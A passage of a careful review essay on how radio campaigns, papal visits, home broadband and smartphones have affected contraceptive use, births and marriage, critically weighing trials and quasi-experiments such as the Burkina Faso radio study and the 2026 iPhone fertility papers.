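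The researchers chose 16 local radio stations whose broadcast areas barely overlapped, paired stations whose areas had similar levels of contraceptive use, and randomly assigned half of the stations to carry a family planning campaign from June 2016 to December 2018. Development Media International, a non-profit that specialises in such campaigns, supplied ten 90-second spots a day and three hour-long phone-in programmes a week. The broadcasts covered the available methods, worries about side effects and the benefits of spacing births, often through stories. They took up 17% of peak listening time, mostly in place of debates and call-in shows, and came to about 195 hours a year, compared with 31 hours of family planning content on the other eight stations.

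To vary access, the researchers took households without a radio and offered solar-powered sets to the women in a randomly chosen half of them, both inside and outside the campaign areas. Staff could find only 72% of the selected women, and some sets later broke. Even so, the women who received a radio listened for over an hour more a week, which roughly doubled their exposure. These are the shares of women using modern contraception about a year and a half later, with the levels worked out from the percentage changes in the paper:

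| | No radio offered | Radio offered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual programmes | about 33% | about 28% | −4.6 percentage points |
| Campaign | about 33% | about 38% | +5.3 percentage points |

Both differences are statistically significant, though not overwhelmingly so. If radios had no effect, differences this large would appear by chance about 4% and 3% of the time. Radios lowered contraceptive use in areas with the usual programmes and raised it in areas with the campaign. Among women offered a radio, the campaign made a difference of about ten points. Results from only one type of area would therefore have been misleading about the other.

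The fall in areas with the usual programmes is surprising because television in Brazil and India seemed to have the opposite effect. Glennerster and colleagues suggest that local radio pressured women to behave like the people around them, most of whom did not use contraception. Debates and call-in shows took up about 17% of peak time on these stations, and managers recalled listeners phoning in to condemn family planning. The fall was largest, at 8.7 points, among women who did not want to become pregnant but were not using contraception when the study began.

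The researchers call this explanation a conjecture, and the trial did not test it directly. But it could also account for the Brazilian result, since Globo exposed poor and rural viewers to a national culture in which families were smaller than their own. If so, a new medium moves people towards the norms it exposes them to, which need not favour having fewer children. On a social media feed, the ranking partly determines which norms users see.

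The researchers also compared all the women they surveyed in campaign areas with all those elsewhere, whether or not they had been offered a radio. Use of modern contraception was 5.1 percentage points higher in the campaign areas (about 34.6% compared with 29.5%). After two and a half years of hearing the messages, women may have told interviewers what they thought the interviewers wanted to hear, but clinic records suggest that much of the increase was real. Health centres near the campaign stations distributed 11% more injectable contraceptives, and the increase for pills was similar but less certain.

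The effect on births is less clear. In the 12 months before the final survey, 15.9% of women in the campaign areas gave birth, compared with 17.4% in the comparison areas, which is about 9% lower. If the campaign had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The researchers had not named births as an outcome in advance because they expected too few to detect a change. With only one year of births, the fall could also mean that women delayed births rather than had fewer.

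Glennerster and colleagues expect a nationwide campaign to result in about 200,000 more women using contraception and 10,000 fewer births a year, or one fewer birth for every 20 additional users. This projection is more cautious than the survey figures, which would imply one fewer birth for every three or four additional users. Murray works for Development Media International, although she did not handle the data. The trial is good evidence that the campaign changed contraceptive use, but only suggestive evidence that it lowered births.

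### A radio drama in Tanzania

An older study, of the Tanzanian radio soap opera *Twende na Wakati* ("Let's go with the times"), appears to show a much larger effect. The drama carried messages about family planning and HIV and ran from 1993 to 1997. By agreement with the researchers, the transmitter in the Dodoma area did not broadcast it until 1995, so the area served as a comparison. Dodoma was the only area whose transmitter already carried its own programmes for part of the day, so the choice was not random.

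The drama was popular. The Communication Initiative reports that 53% of people in the broadcast area had listened at least once by 1995, and that 75% of people in Dodoma had done so by 1997. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2012) reviewed the main paper on family planning, by Rogers and colleagues, and compiled its results:

| Change over two years | Broadcast area, 1993–95 (drama on air) | Dodoma, 1993–95 (no drama) | Dodoma, 1995–97 (drama on air) |
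|---|---|---|---|
| Married women using family planning | +10 points | −11 points | +16 points |
| People who believe they can determine their family size | +11 points | +6 points | +19 points |
| Ideal number of children | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Married women currently pregnant | −3 points | +1 point | −7 points |

The difference-in-differences estimate is that the drama raised contraceptive use by 21 points between 1993 and 1995, four times the effect of the campaign in Burkina Faso. But more than half of that estimate comes from the drop in Dodoma, which the drama cannot explain because it was not on the air there. If something unrelated temporarily lowered use in Dodoma, or if the 1995 survey there happened to reach unusual respondents, the 16-point rise by 1997 could be partly a return to normal.

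Records from 70 clinics are more persuasive because they follow the change month by month. In the broadcast area, the average number of contraceptive users per clinic grew by 0.7 a month before the drama began and by 1.6 a month afterwards. In Dodoma, growth barely changed over the same period, at about 0.5 to 0.6 a month, then doubled to 1.2 after the drama arrived there. Some other cause is unlikely to have coincided with the start of the broadcasts in both places.

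GiveWell nevertheless considered the study weak evidence of cause and effect. People in Dodoma were better off and more likely to own a radio, and other radio programmes about health were running nationally. The share of people with family planning services in their own village also rose between 1993 and 1997, from 45% to 78% in the broadcast area and from 73% to 87% in Dodoma. These new services probably account for part of the rise in contraceptive use. The effect on pregnancies was not statistically significant between 1993 and 1995, so the study offers little direct evidence about births.

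### Can messages raise births?

The Burkinabe and Tanzanian programmes both promoted family planning. Most of the evidence on messages in the other direction comes from visits by Pope John Paul II, who condemned contraception and abortion and encouraged marriage. Bassi and Rasul (2017), in *Persuasion*, studied his visit to Brazil in October 1991. A national health survey happened to be in the field before, during and after the visit, so they could compare women interviewed just before it with women interviewed just after. The visit reduced intentions to use contraception by more than 40%, and births rose nine months later. In the long run, however, they found only a timing effect, with some women having children sooner.

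Iyer, Lopez de mesa Moyano and Moorthy (2024), in *Religion and Demography*, report much larger and longer-lasting effects. They used women's birth histories to study 16 visits by the same Pope to 13 Latin American countries between 1979 and 1996. After 15 of the visits, women were more likely to conceive over the next few years than before. On average, the monthly chance of conceiving rose by 0.43 percentage points, from about 1.5%.

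An increase of more than a quarter is hard to believe when fertility was falling fast across the region. The estimate compares the same women before and after a visit, adjusting for age, number of children and a steady time trend, but it has no comparison group of women in countries without a visit. Most of the increase occurred among women who had no children before the Pope came, and because they had not given birth earlier, their measured chance of conceiving was almost bound to rise. When Iyer and colleagues combined the countries and distinguished regions the Pope visited from those he did not, the lasting increase in the visited regions was only 0.06 points, or about 4%.

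They also tested whether the content of the Pope's speeches mattered, by counting how often he mentioned particular subjects in the Vatican's archive. This is the closest available evidence on messages in favour of family life. Twice as much emphasis on marriage went with a rise of 0.36 points in the monthly chance of conceiving and 0.27 points in the chance of a first marriage. Conceptions also rose more after visits when he spoke about contraception or abortion, and less after visits when he spoke about premarital sex.

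These patterns are plausible, but the speeches differed only between 16 visits, and the countries differed in many other ways. The Pope may have talked about marriage where he or the local bishops thought people were ready to listen. The results draw on the histories of thousands of women, and their very high statistical significance therefore overstates the strength of the evidence about the message. Research on papal visits in Italy, which Iyer and colleagues cite, found fewer abortions but no increase in births, perhaps because couples took more care to avoid pregnancy.

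There appears to be no randomised trial of a campaign for larger families. The papal visits were also exceptional. In Paraguay, about 500,000 people, an eighth of the population, came to hear the Pope speak on his arrival. If even a visit on that scale mainly changed when Brazilian women had children, a few more positive videos about parenthood in a feed seem unlikely to do much for completed family size. However, a feed can repeat its message every day, unlike a papal visit.

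### What people know and how many children they want

In Burkina Faso and Tanzania, people's behaviour changed, but the broadcasts did not change how many children they wanted. The Burkinabe campaign reduced the share of women who believed modern contraception causes sterility from 26% to 17%, and the share who believed it makes women ill from 38% to 30%. It had no detectable effect on the ideal number of children or the preferred gap between births. In Tanzania, the ideal number of children fell slightly more in the area without the drama than in the area with it.

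The Burkinabe campaign mostly affected women who already had a reason to use contraception. Among women who wanted to avoid pregnancy but were not using contraception at the start, 33% were using it at the end in the campaign areas, compared with 27% in the other areas. Among women already using it at the start, many of whom would otherwise have stopped, 59% were using it at the end in the campaign areas, compared with 48% elsewhere. The campaign had no effect on women who had no such unmet need.

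The information also has to be new. Women who received a radio in areas where stations aired their usual programmes heard more about family planning than before, but their knowledge did not improve. Station directors said they mainly announced the weeks when contraception was free, which most women already knew about. Price may not have been the main obstacle anyway, because free contraception had a negligible effect on fertility in a separate experiment in Burkina Faso cited by Iyer and colleagues.

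The evidence suggests that information about a method people already want changes behaviour more reliably than an attempt to change how many children they want. But this rests on two African studies, only one of them randomised, and contraceptive use changed more clearly than births. The Burkinabe campaign also concentrated on gaps in knowledge, so it was a weak test of whether media can change preferences. Some preferences may be easier to change than others. The ideal age for women to marry rose by 0.9 years in Tanzania's broadcast area and by 0.1 in Dodoma, although Dodoma saw little further change once the drama was broadcast there. These campaigns also had two or three years to influence their audiences, while the Brazilian novelas had many.

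A feed has less new information to offer in rich countries, where most adults know the main methods of contraception. Even in Burkina Faso, where many women had a strong motive and mistaken beliefs, Glennerster and colleagues calculate that two and a half years of daily broadcasts changed the behaviour of about 8% of the women who were exposed to them and would not otherwise have used contraception.

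## The spread of home broadband: effects in both directions

Unlike a radio campaign with a single message, a home internet connection lets people work from home, look for a partner, read about contraception or spend the evening alone. The main studies of fixed broadband find more births among better-educated German women over 25, fewer births among American teenagers, and more marriages among Americans in their twenties. Each of these effects is in a plausible direction for the group concerned, but several of the estimates are too large or too uncertain to accept without caution.

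### Births in Germany

Most German households with fast internet got it through DSL, which sends data over ordinary telephone lines. The signal fades along the wire, so homes more than about 4,200 metres from their main distribution frame, where local phone lines come together, were much more expensive to connect. In parts of East Germany, the obstacle was the fibre-optic telephone lines installed after reunification, which were the best available at the time but turned out to be incompatible with DSL.

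Billari, Giuntella and Stella (2019), in *Does broadband Internet affect fertility?*, used these accidents of network design as instrumental variables for having DSL at home. They concluded that broadband raised births among highly educated women aged 25 to 45 by helping them combine work with children. The 2017 working paper, by Billari, Giuntella and Stella, used survey data on about 17,500 people from 2008 to 2012 and gives these estimates:

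| Group | Average chance of a birth in a year | Estimated change with DSL (percentage points) | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly educated women, 25–45 | 7.2% | +12.0 | 0 to +24 |
| Less educated women, 25–45 | 6.3% | −10.0 | −35 to +15 |
| All women, 17–24 | 4.1% | −1.2 | −18 to +16 |
| Highly educated men, 25–45 | 7.9% | +5.4 | −7 to +18 |
| Less educated men, 25–45 | 7.6% | +1.6 | −29 to +32 |

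"Highly educated" here includes everyone who finished at least the middle track of secondary school, a group that makes up 73% of the observations on women over 25.

Only the first estimate is statistically significant, and barely so. The others are too imprecise to rule out an effect on those groups. The 22-point gap between the two groups of older women could also be due to chance, since its standard error is about 14. These data do not establish the "digital divide" in fertility that Billari and colleagues warn of, though it is plausible.

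The 12-point estimate is also too large to apply to highly educated women in general. About 82% of the people in the survey had DSL. If DSL raised the birth rate by 12 points among all highly educated women who had it, the rate among those without it would have to be negative for the average to be 7.2%. The estimate applies only to households whose access depended on the old network, and they may have responded more strongly than others. But the true effect is probably much closer to the bottom of the range than to the middle.

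The figure is so large partly because of the instrument. Homes beyond the 4,200-metre limit were only about 12.5 percentage points less likely to have DSL, so the method multiplies a difference in births of roughly 1.5 points by eight. This also multiplies any part of the difference that was unrelated to broadband. For example, homes far from the exchange may more often have been in villages where families were larger.

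Billari and colleagues addressed this in several ways. The result hardly changed when they left out people who had moved or allowed for separate trends in 96 regions. However, their placebo test for 2000 to 2004 is uninformative, because it tests for an effect of slow internet, which the distance did not influence, and its standard error is 49 points. A better test would be whether birth rates already differed with distance before DSL arrived. When they averaged the data by municipality, the estimate fell to 6.1 points, with a standard error as large as the estimate itself. The published article does report that county-level data on total fertility support the result. *Does broadband Internet affect fertility in Germany?*, a summary of that article, gives a slightly higher estimate for highly educated women, at 13.3 points.

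The evidence on working from home is suggestive. DSL raised the share of highly educated women who did any work from home by an estimated 29.6 percentage points, but the standard error is 17.9, so the data are compatible with no effect. These women were also more likely to work part-time, worked about 15 fewer hours a week and spent 3.4 more hours on childcare on a typical weekday. All of these changes could also follow a birth that had nothing to do with broadband, so they are weak evidence about why births rose.

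The pattern of births fits the explanation somewhat better. Among highly educated women who already had a child, DSL raised the yearly chance of another by 19.2 percentage points (standard error 8.2), compared with 4.3 points (9.4) for a first child. One would expect this if broadband mainly helped mothers trying to keep a job. Slow internet, which is good enough for reading about pregnancy or contraception but not for many kinds of remote work, was not associated with births. But the survey covers only five years, so some of these women may have had a second child sooner without having more children overall.

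### Teenage births in the United States

*Offline effects of online connecting* (Guldi and Herbst, 2016) estimates how broadband affected teenage births in American counties between 1999 and 2007. It measures coverage as the share of a county's population living in postal areas where at least one broadband provider had a customer. It adjusts for local conditions such as income, unemployment and welfare spending, and allows births in each county to follow their own straight-line trend. Going from no coverage to full coverage lowered births by an estimated 2.2 per 1,000 women aged 15 to 19 (standard error 1.1), compared with an average rate of 47.

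Most places already had some broadband in 1999, and average coverage rose by only 23 percentage points over the period. The estimate implies that this rise lowered the birth rate by about 0.5 births per 1,000 (2.185 × 0.231). The actual rate fell by 4.9, from 51.8 to 46.8. On these figures, broadband explains about 10% of the decline, with a margin of error from almost nothing to 20%.

The article puts the share at "at least 7%", but this seems to be a mistake. It divides the 0.5 by the 1999 coverage rate instead of the birth rate. A 2015 draft by Guldi and Herbst did the calculation correctly and reported 13%, because its estimate of the effect was larger.

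The best evidence for the effect comes from counties that had almost no broadband in 1999. Teenage births had been falling at a similar pace across these counties, then fell faster in those that reached full coverage by 2002. But the effect is no longer statistically significant when Guldi and Herbst analyse percentage changes in the birth rate (a fall of 2.8%, with a standard error of 2.3) or look at urban and rural counties separately.

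It is also unclear how closely the coverage measure tracks teenagers' internet use. Nearly all of the increase in coverage came between 1999 and 2003, but only 3% of American adults had broadband at home in 2000, and 47% in 2007. Many of the early customers were probably businesses, schools and libraries. Such a rough measure would usually make an effect look smaller than it is. But broadband also brought jobs to some areas, and those jobs may have affected teenage births.

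The study does not establish why births fell. Abortion rates barely changed. Gonorrhoea became less common, which would fit either less sex or more condom use, but the decline was not statistically significant.

### Marriage among Americans in their twenties

*The impact of Internet diffusion on marriage rates* (Bellou, 2015) found that broadband increased marriage. Bellou used survey data on about 180,000 white Americans aged 21 to 30, from 1990–95, before home broadband existed, and from 2001–06. Each additional broadband line per 100 people in a state raised the share who had ever married by 0.52 percentage points (standard error 0.16). The estimate rose to 1.3 points when she used the number of home telephones per family in 1955 as an instrument for broadband, because states that adopted the telephone quickly also adopted broadband quickly.

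By the end of 2005, there were 14 broadband lines per 100 people. Bellou calculates that marriage rates in this age group were 13% to 33% higher than they would have been without broadband. In 2006, 41% of the group had ever married. Her lower estimate implies that about 34% would have married without broadband, and her higher estimate implies about 23%.

Effects of this size are hard to believe. Even the lower estimate implies that more than one in six married people in their twenties would still have been single without broadband. In a survey that Bellou cites, 11% of couples who met between 1999 and 2003 met online, rising to 20% for those who met between 2004 and 2006, and many of these people would presumably have married someone else without the internet. The internet can also help people find events where they meet in person, but probably not often enough to explain the rest of the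 estimated effect.

The results for people aged 16 to 20 are a clearer sign of a problem with the method. By this estimate, each additional line raised the share who had ever married by 0.56 percentage points, or almost 8 points for 14 lines. But only 6.5% of this age group had ever married in 1990, and marriage at young ages was becoming rarer, so the estimate implies that the share would have been below zero without broadband. It probably reflects some other difference between states that adopted broadband quickly and states that did not.

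Bellou tested whether marriage trends in the states were already diverging before broadband spread. The growth of broadband after 2000 did not predict changes in marriage between 1985 and 1990, so the states had not been diverging in the late 1980s, though they could have begun to later for unrelated reasons. Broadband may well have led to some additional marriages, but the study is better evidence that it increased marriage than of how large the increase was.

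Some of the effect could also be timing. Bellou found no clear effect among people aged 31 to 35, and she notes that the long decline in marriage among people in their twenties was mostly a delay. If broadband only helped people find a spouse sooner, it would have partly reversed that delay without changing how many people eventually married. But the older group had broadband for only a few years of their twenties, so we can't tell from these data whether this happened.

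### Divorce, and evidence from other countries

Bellou found that broadband also made people who had ever married more likely to be currently married and less likely to be divorced or separated. Marriages may have lasted longer, or people may have remarried faster. Other American evidence is mixed. In 2011, Kendall found no evidence that rising internet use increased divorce, but in 2014, Valenzuela and colleagues linked internet access to more divorce. In rural counties, growing access to broadband or mobile internet between 2008 and 2015 was associated with fewer marriages and more divorces.

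Research in China has linked the internet to more divorce. *The effect of broadband internet on divorce in China* (Zheng, Duan and Ward, 2019) used provincial data from 2002 to 2014 and found that divorces rose by 0.008% for every 1% increase in broadband subscribers. At that rate, doubling subscribers would raise divorces by less than 1%, but subscriptions multiplied many times over in those years, so the total effect could be larger. *Internet Use and Better-Informed Divorce in China* reports the same association in both provincial data and a national survey of individuals. Unhappily married people may spend more time online, which would produce an association among individuals even if the internet had no effect.

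There is little comparable research on fixed broadband and births in low- and middle-income countries, where many people first went online with a phone.

### Why the direction varies

Broadband can make it easier to have a child only for people who can work from home, mostly those with office jobs. It also matters most to people who already have a small child or are about to have one. Any increase in births should therefore be largest among better-educated women in their late twenties and thirties, as it was in Germany.

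As in Burkina Faso, information about contraception should matter most to people who want to avoid pregnancy, including most American teenagers. Such information is less likely to matter in Germany, which had one of the lowest teenage pregnancy rates in the world. The German estimate for women under 25 neither confirms nor contradicts the American effect of about 0.2 percentage points a year, because the German study could have missed an effect many times that size.

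The internet's effect on partner search mainly matters for single people, and even in theory it could make marriage more or less likely. Suppose a woman meets two possible partners a year and would marry one in five of them. She can expect to meet 0.4 suitable partners a year. If the internet lets her meet four a year but she becomes choosier and would marry only one in ten, the figure is still 0.4. She becomes more likely to marry only if the extra meetings outweigh her higher standards. The internet may also change whom people marry without changing how many do. *The Strength of Absent Ties* (2017) found more marriages between people of different races in American states where broadband had been more widespread three years earlier.

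Broadband may also have reduced the time people spend together, which would work against the effects above. Among single Americans in their twenties, Bellou found that each additional broadband line per 100 people reduced time spent socialising by about 10 minutes a day, from an average of 110. Time spent alone at a computer rose by less than 2 minutes, so computer use at home cannot explain most of the drop, and the 10-minute estimate is probably too large. If some of the drop is real, people were marrying more while seeing less of each other, perhaps because they could look for a partner more efficiently.

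The overall effect on a country's births depends on each group's share of births, so broadband could raise births in one country and lower them in another even if it affected each group the same way in both. Suppose that broadband lowers births by 5% among women under 25 and raises them by 2% among older women. If the younger women have 20% of all births, total births rise by 0.6%. If they have 40%, total births fall by 0.8%.

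The three main studies estimate the effects of broadband access, and most of their data predate the spread of feeds ranked by predicted engagement. Bellou's data end in 2006 and Guldi and Herbst's in 2007, and Facebook only opened to teenagers in 2006. The German data run to 2012, when ranked feeds existed, but the study compares people with and without DSL, whatever they used it for. Working from home, the explanation that best fits the German results, also has little to do with how posts are ranked. Ranking could more plausibly affect what people learn about contraception and parenthood, whom they meet, and how much time they spend online.

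## Smartphones and mobile networks: the 2026 studies and their critics

The iPhone went on sale in the United States on 29 June 2007, but until 10 February 2011 it worked only with a contract from AT&T, one of four national mobile carriers. AT&T's mobile broadband network covered all of South Dakota and none of Montana. Myers and Hooper used such differences in coverage to estimate the iPhone's effect on births, and concluded that it caused between a third and a half of the fall in the US general fertility rate from 2007 to 2011. That range is probably too high, because the places AT&T covered differed from the rest in many other ways and the fall in births coincided with a deep recession.

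### How the iPhone study works

Myers and Hooper used a map of AT&T's coverage at the end of 2010 to compare 914 counties where the network reached more than 90% of residents with 1,399 counties where it reached less than 10%. They left out the 794 counties in between. Because pregnancy takes nine months, they treated 2008 as the first year in which the iPhone could have affected births.

Between 2007 and 2011, the teenage birth rate fell by 26.0% in the covered counties and 13.8% in the uncovered ones. Among women in their twenties, the birth rate fell by 14.6% and 10.0%, respectively. But in the average covered county, 66% of people lived in urban areas and median household income was about $74,000, compared with 28% and $56,000 in the average uncovered county. Myers and Hooper therefore used two methods to make the comparison fairer.

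Entropy balancing gives more weight to the uncovered counties that most resemble the covered ones, so that the two groups match, on average, in their shares of Black, Hispanic and urban residents and in their 2008 Republican vote. The main version also adjusts for local unemployment, poverty, incomes and house prices, and for anything that affected a whole state in a particular year.

Synthetic difference-in-differences matches counties on past birth trends instead. Suppose births in the covered counties were falling by 1% a year before the iPhone. The method weights the uncovered counties so that their weighted average was also falling by about 1% a year, even if it started from a different level. It then measures how much the gap between the two groups changed from 2008 onwards.

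These are the estimated effects on birth rates, averaged over 2008 to 2011:

| Age | Entropy balancing | Synthetic difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | −4.5% | −8.0% |
| 20–24 | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| 25–29 | −1.0% (not significant) | −1.3% |
| 30–34 | −2.7% | −3.6% |
| 35–39 | −1.4% (not significant) | −1.3% |
| 40–44 | −6.4% (not significant) | −2.5% |

To get a national figure, Myers and Hooper assumed that the effect in each county was proportional to its AT&T coverage, and calculated how many births there would have been with no coverage anywhere. The general fertility rate fell by 6.2 births per 1,000 women between 2007 and 2011. They attribute 2.1 to 3.2 births per 1,000 of that decline, or 33% to 52%, to the iPhone.

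That percentage covers only the first four years of the decline. By 2024, the rate had fallen by about 15 births per 1,000 women, and 2.1 to 3.2 births would be 14% to 21% of that. The figure also depends on women over 30, who account for roughly 30% of the reduction in births attributed to the iPhone. Their birth rate rose slightly between 2007 and 2011, and the estimates imply that it would have risen more without the iPhone. The results for these ages are the least reliable, as the tests on other carriers show.

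### Whether the counties are comparable

Within days, the demographer Jennifer Beam Dowd published a detailed critique, *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?* (Dowd, 2026). She objects to calling the rollout a natural experiment. AT&T built its network where many people lived and incomes were high, and the housing crash hit urban areas especially hard. She cites Schneider's finding that births fell most in the states with the most foreclosures and unemployment. If the recession lowered births more in rich, urban counties, the method would count the difference as an effect of the iPhone.

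Myers and Hooper adjust for local economic conditions, and their estimates for women under 25 remain negative and significant in every version. But in making the adjustment, they assume that a given rise in unemployment affects births equally in a wealthy suburb and a poor farming county, which Dowd doubts.

Entropy balancing also relies heavily on a few unusual counties. Statisticians measure this with an effective sample size, which falls as the weights become more unequal. For example, if one of ten counties has half the total weight and the other nine share the rest equally, the effective sample size is 3.6 rather than 10. The 1,399 uncovered counties have an effective sample size of 77.

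Even the weighted counties are not much like the covered ones. Their median household income was still only about $58,000. They are probably far smaller too, since the average covered county had about 54,000 women of childbearing age, while the average uncovered county had fewer than 4,000. A small county can have the same urban share as a large city if most of its people live in one town.

*The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) reports that after 2007 the teenage birth rate fell by 8.4% a year in large urban counties and 6.2% a year in rural ones. Over four years, the gap adds up to almost 9 percentage points, about the same as the synthetic method's estimate of the iPhone's effect. Phones might have caused the gap, but these averages run to 2020, and rural counties also had smartphones for much of that time.

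Another warning sign is that births among younger women in the covered counties began to fall relative to the weighted comparison group in 2006, the year before the iPhone went on sale. When Myers and Hooper tested the data as if the iPhone had arrived in 2006, entropy balancing produced a significant fall of 3.9% at ages 20 to 24, more than the 3.2% it found for the real launch. In five of the six age groups, the largest false effect was bigger than the real estimate for 2008.

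Myers and Hooper therefore trust the synthetic method more, because its placebo estimates are close to zero for women under 25. Dowd replies that these placebo tests end before the recession began, so they cannot show whether the recession affected the two groups differently. The method also had only a few years of fairly flat birth rates to match on, and many counties could look similar over such a short period.

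One of the study's checks suggests that differences between urban and rural counties inflate the main result. T-Mobile sold the first Android phone in 2008, so Myers and Hooper repeated the analysis without the counties T-Mobile served. That left 369 covered counties, most of them more rural. The estimated fall in births shrank from 8.0% to between 4% and 5% at ages 15 to 19, and from 6.6% to under 4% at ages 20 to 24. These effects are little more than half as large as the main ones, though Myers and Hooper describe the results as similar. Lower iPhone sales in rural areas could also explain part of this difference.

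### Tests on other carriers

Verizon and Sprint also had fast mobile networks, but they did not sell Android phones until late 2009 or the iPhone until 2011. Myers and Hooper applied the synthetic method to counties that had one of these networks but little or no AT&T coverage. If births were about to fall anyway in places with fast mobile coverage, the test should find a false effect in 2008 and 2009.

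For teenagers, the estimates were close to zero for both networks. At ages 20 to 24, the Verizon estimate was close to zero, but the Sprint estimate was a significant fall of 3.1%, nearly half the size of the AT&T effect. Verizon coverage was also associated with significant falls of about 3% to 5% among women aged 25 to 39, although Verizon offered neither kind of smartphone. The abstract nevertheless describes the tests on other carriers as null. In an appendix, Myers and Hooper acknowledge the failures at older ages and say that their central claims rest on women aged 15 to 24. However, their national figure of 33% to 52% includes women of all ages.

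The good results for teenagers also offer limited reassurance. All the counties in these tests had little or no AT&T coverage, so the tests mostly compare rural places with each other. They cannot show whether births in cities were diverging from births in the countryside, which is the main worry about the AT&T comparison.

Myers and Hooper see further support in the change in births after Verizon and Sprint got Android phones. By 2011, births in the Sprint counties had fallen by about 8% at ages 15 to 24, though births to women aged 20 to 24 had started falling there before Android arrived. In the Verizon counties, births to teenagers fell by about 3%, which was not significant, and births to women aged 20 to 24 did not fall, despite a $100 million marketing campaign for Verizon's Droid phone.

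### Which women had fewer births

Using the synthetic method, Myers and Hooper find that the iPhone lowered births by 4.2% among White women and 4.9% among Hispanic women. They find no detectable effect among Black women, for whom the estimate is a 1.0% increase, and say this result is hard to reconcile with their explanation. They suggest that Black women with smartphones may have been less likely to choose an iPhone, or that the method may have failed to remove earlier trends in their births.

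The result matters because the birth rate also fell among Black teenagers. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo find that after 2007 the teenage birth rate fell by at least 6.3% a year in each of the five racial and ethnic groups they examine. If the iPhone had no effect on Black teenagers, something else lowered their birth rate, and it could have lowered the rate in other groups too.

The effect was also about the same for married women (3.9%) as for unmarried women (4.3%), and for first births (4.3%) as for later ones (4.4%). If the iPhone mainly stopped young people from meeting, one would expect the largest effect among single women without children. Dowd thinks such an even pattern looks more like the effect of a recession. Phones could also reduce sex between people who already live together, but it would be surprising if that effect were just as large.

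### What the estimate implies for iPhone owners

In May 2011, a Pew Research Center survey found that 12.0% of American women and 13.1% of men aged 20 to 24 owned an iPhone. Since owners had to live where AT&T had coverage, Myers and Hooper estimated that the shares in covered counties were about 14% and 15%. If only a woman's own phone mattered, a 3.2% fall in births among all women aged 20 to 24 would require a 23% fall among owners (3.2 divided by 14), and a 6.6% fall would require a 47% fall. The required falls would actually be larger, because fewer people owned an iPhone earlier in the period.

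Myers and Hooper make the numbers more plausible by assuming that an iPhone affects a couple if either partner has one. If people paired up at random, 27% of couples in covered counties would include an owner. Births at ages 20 to 24 were an estimated 3.7% or 10.1% lower by 2011, depending on the method, so births among these couples would have to fall by 14% to 37%. For teenagers, the same calculation gives 40% to 56%. If iPhone owners tended to date one another, fewer couples would include an owner, and births among those couples would have to fall even further.

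These effects are very large for a phone that few people had. Myers and Hooper point out that the iPhone could also have affected people who did not own one. If a party doesn't happen because a few friends stay at home with their phones, nobody can meet a partner there. This explanation is plausible today, but it is harder to believe of a time when about one young person in seven had an iPhone. It also fits poorly with the national figure, which assumes that the effect is proportional to coverage. That assumption should not hold if phones matter mostly when many friends have them.

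Early iPhones could not do much, either. As Dowd points out, the first model used a slow network and had no App Store until July 2008. It cost $499, plus at least $60 a month for two years, which few teenagers could afford. Yet the synthetic method already finds a sizeable fall in teenage births in 2008, from pregnancies that began between about April 2007 and March 2008. When Myers and Hooper end the analysis in 2009, the estimated falls are still about 6% at ages 15 to 19 and 4% at ages 20 to 24.

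Myers and Hooper defend their estimates by noting that people in uncovered counties could reach much of the same material over Wi-Fi or on other phones, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true one. That is true, but it does not explain why so much of the effect appears so early.

Dowd usefully suggests checking whether AT&T coverage also predicts outcomes that the iPhone should not have affected, such as foreclosures or drug overdoses. If it did, the fall in births would probably reflect local economic conditions. In late August 2026, the abstract of Myers and Hooper's working paper on the website of its publisher, the National Bureau of Economic Research, still gave the original figures.

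The iPhone may have lowered births among young women somewhat by 2011. Entropy balancing and the more rural comparison both give a reduction of about 3% to 5% for women under 25, and even these estimates probably include some effect of the recession. The range of 33% to 52% is not a reliable estimate of how much of the national decline the iPhone caused.

### Teenage births around the world

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo make a broader claim. They treat the iPhone as a marker for smartphones and fast mobile internet in general, and argue that teenagers' social lives moved from in-person meetings to phones once enough of their friends had smartphones. They first point out that teenage birth rates began falling faster in many countries at about the same time. In 19 high-income countries, the median annual fall was 0.3% in 2007, 3.6% in 2009 and 5.7% in 2010, and it then stayed between 6% and 8%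 until 2017.

American health policy cannot have caused the same change in Norway and Japan. The recession is also unlikely to be the whole cause. Australia avoided a recession, yet its teenage birth rate went from roughly flat in 2007 to falling by about 7% a year by 2010.

For a wider group of 128 countries, the researchers dated the arrival of smartphones to the year the iPhone went on sale or the year the country reached 80 mobile subscriptions per 100 people, whichever came later. The median annual fall in the teenage birth rate was 0.9% before that date and 3.3% three to six years after it. The change was 4.7 percentage points in the 19 rich countries and 1.2 points in the mostly poor countries where mobile subscriptions grew late.

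This analysis has no comparison group. The iPhone reached nearly all of the rich countries in 2007 or 2008, so anything else that changed worldwide at that time would produce the same pattern. In the wider group, the fall also speeds up gradually over about ten years rather than sharply when phones arrive.

The timing is another difficulty. In *Wide and Shallow*, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo report that smartphones reached half the population in about 2012 in the United States and South Korea, and in 2013 or 2014 in Japan and Western Europe. Teenage births began to fall faster several years earlier.

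They answer that ordinary mobile phones had already prepared the change. Among American teenagers, ownership of any mobile phone rose from 45% in late 2004 to 63% in autumn 2006. But all 19 rich countries had reached 80 mobile subscriptions per 100 people by the time they got the iPhone. If ordinary phones were enough, teenage births should have started falling faster in different years, depending on when each country's teenagers got them, rather than almost everywhere around 2008.

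### Terrain and 4G coverage

To go beyond comparing dates, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo use terrain ruggedness as an instrumental variable for 4G coverage, since rugged counties had less of it. Across 3,084 American counties, they compare the change in the teenage birth rate between 2003 and 2018 with average 4G coverage in the 2010s, using only the differences in coverage that terrain predicts. They adjust for state, education, race, population, land area and the 2003 birth rate.

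Each additional 10 percentage points of coverage lowered the teenage birth rate by about 9% (a fall of 0.098 in its logarithm, with a standard error of 0.024). Going from no coverage to full coverage would multiply the birth rate by e^(−0.98), or about 0.38, a fall of 62%.

The national teenage birth rate fell by 60% between 2003 and 2019. Companies were still building the network, so average coverage over the decade was below 100%, but even with an average of 70%, these estimates would imply a fall of 50%. Better contraception and all other causes would then explain little of the decline.

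4G cannot have had such a large effect, because commercial 4G service began in the United States in December 2010, and about two fifths of the fall in the teenage birth rate since 2007 had already happened by 2011. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo respond that 4G coverage is a proxy for digital infrastructure in general. In that case, the estimate does not isolate the effect of 4G, and terrain could be affecting births through several kinds of network.

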